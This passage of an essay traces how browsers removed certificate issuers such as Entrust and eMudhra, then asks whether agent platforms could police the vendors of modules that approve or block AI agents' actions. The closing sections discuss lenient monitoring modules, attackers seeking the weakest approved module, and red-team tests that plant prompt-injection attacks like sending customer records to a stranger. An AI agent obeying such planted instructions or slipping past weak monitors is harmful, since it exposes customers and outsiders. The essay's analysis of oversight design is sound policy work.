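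In April 2018, Chrome began rejecting the riskiest certificates, those issued before June 2016. It scheduled the rejection of the rest for October 2018, so most websites had more than a year to replace theirs. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the removal as a consensus among browsers. The consensus mattered because a browser acting alone might have lost users to one that still opened the same websites.

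Chrome used the logs to make the removal of Entrust even less disruptive. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced in June that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after a date in November and accept older ones until they expired. Chrome uses the log's timestamp to tell new certificates from old ones, because Entrust could have backdated a certificate but not its log entry.

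The announcement doesn't mention any attack on users. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blames a misreading of the rules and says its attempts to fix this led to further mistakes that had nothing to do with security. Google justified the expulsion by saying that Entrust had repeatedly promised improvements and failed to deliver them. A browser maker can't directly observe how an issuer would handle a serious break-in, so the issuer's record on small failures is some of the best evidence available.

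Browsers could practically expel Entrust because certificate issuers are interchangeable. Its customers could buy a certificate from any other accepted issuer, and it would work the same way. In the inspection markets, easy switching meant that strict inspectors lost business. Here it also lets browsers remove a bad issuer with tolerable disruption to its customers.

Switching certificate issuers should become easier. Encryption Consulting describes an industry decision to cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 200 days, then 100 and finally 47. From March 2027, Chrome will require issuers to support automatic issuance and renewal. Once the 47-day limit applies, the last certificates from an expelled issuer will expire within seven weeks, compared with more than a year when Chrome removed Entrust.

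### Eight weak keys in 2026

The new system faced a serious test in October 2026. The Indian issuer eMudhra had generated eight of its signing keys so badly that anyone could work them out from its public certificates and then impersonate any website. The keys dated from April 2025 (*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, 2026), so the flaw had existed for 18 months, during which at least one yearly audit should have taken place.

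Browsers acted quickly once someone reported the flaw. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. The logs had no entries for these keys during the 18 months, so browsers that require logging could not have accepted a false certificate. After DigiNotar, nobody had been able to use logs to rule out further attacks.

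Many command-line tools and programs written in languages such as Python lacked this protection because they neither require certificates to be logged nor check whether they have been revoked, so they needed updates. Nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against them. AI agents often run on this kind of software, so an agent connecting to an email service could have been exposed while an employee using the same service in a browser was safe.

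eMudhra's board decided on 22 October to leave the business. The Chrome Root Program (2026), in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, announced that Chrome would also reject new certificates from eMudhra's remaining root, with a cut-off of 16 November. It said that eMudhra had not answered questions about its other keys convincingly.

EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reports that the company first estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. Some customers had trouble, and Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links to complaints about Indian government pages that wouldn't load.

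### Who checks the browser makers

The reforms gave a few companies a great deal of power. Under its policy, Google makes decisions about certificate issuers at its "sole discretion". When Chrome dropped Chunghwa Telecom as a trusted issuer in 2025, an American company in effect required Taiwan's government to find another supplier. The decision affected thousands of Taiwanese government and public-service websites.

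Google also issues certificates through its subsidiary, Google Trust Services, so it sets the terms on which rival issuers reach Chrome's users. Microsoft is in a similar position with antivirus vendors.

Several things limit this power. Under Google's policy, no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements. Incident reports are public, so outsiders can compare how browsers treat different issuers. A company can also accept an expelled issuer on its own computers.

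Google consults issuers before changing its rules. A draft in late 2024 drew 98 comments from 19 issuers in the first round, and Google changed the text in response, according to its *CA/Browser Forum F2F 64* (2025). Issuers' feedback also helped persuade Google to extend a proposed age limit for root certificates from 7 years to 15, according to its *Moving Forward, Together*. But Google could stop consulting at any time. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla probably restrain it more, because they keep their own lists of trusted issuers and would notice if Google expelled a rival for no good reason.

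### Could agent platforms do the same?

A company that hosts agents could easily copy some of these rules by requiring oversight vendors to answer within the time limit, report outages publicly and announce changes to their models. It could also copy Chrome's rule that issuers "MUST NOT assume trust is transferable", under which an issuer normally has to give 30 days' notice of a sale and may have to apply again. By contrast, the buyer of the QuickLens browser extension inherited its "Featured" badge.

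Public logs would be much harder to copy. A certificate is public and contains little more than an address and a key, but a verdict on an agent's email means little without the private conversation behind it. A host could instead publish totals, such as how often each module blocks an action or answers late. If one module blocked a hundredth as many actions as its rivals, people would ask why, but the totals couldn't show whether the module was too lenient or its customers ran safer agents.

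A host could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each verdict. An auditor with permission to read the private record could then check whether anyone had altered the record. This would address the problem with DigiNotar's logs, but it wouldn't show whether the verdict was right.

When a certificate is issued, someone usually knows whether it should have been. Google, for example, knows whether it asked for a certificate for google.com. There may be no one who knows whether a module was right to allow an agent's action. If the deployer thinks a sales message was persuasive and the recipient thinks it was misleading, the module that allowed it made a mistake only if the recipient is right.

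Entrust's removal suggests a partial solution to this problem. Google only had to show that Entrust kept breaking rules and promises, not that it had endangered anyone. A host could expel an oversight vendor for hiding an outage or secretly replacing its model, without having to decide whether the vendor's disputed verdicts were right. But a vendor could follow every procedure and still miss most attacks.

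To catch that vendor, the host could plant indisputably harmful attacks, such as an instruction to send customer records to a stranger. Suppose it sends each module 100 of these attacks and expels any module that misses more than 20. If the outcomes are independent, a module that misses 10% of such attacks would fail less than once in a thousand tests, and one that misses 30% would fail about 98% of the time. The results would provide little evidence of how well a module catches subtler harms.

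Agent platforms' incentives may be a bigger obstacle than the method of enforcing rules. False certificates harm a browser's own users, so the browser maker has a reason to side with them against a careless issuer. An agent platform's customer is usually the deployer, who may prefer a lenient module. Expelling that module's vendor would annoy the customer to protect outsiders who pay the platform nothing. Platforms might still do it to avoid lawsuits or scandals, but they have less reason to than browser makers.

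Agents need such rules less urgently than the web did, because a careless oversight vendor mostly endangers its own customers and the people their agents deal with. That could change if companies' agents begin to accept one another because any approved module has checked them. An attacker would then look for the most lenient approved module, and, as on the web, a company that had bought a strict one would depend on the worst vendor its platform accepts.
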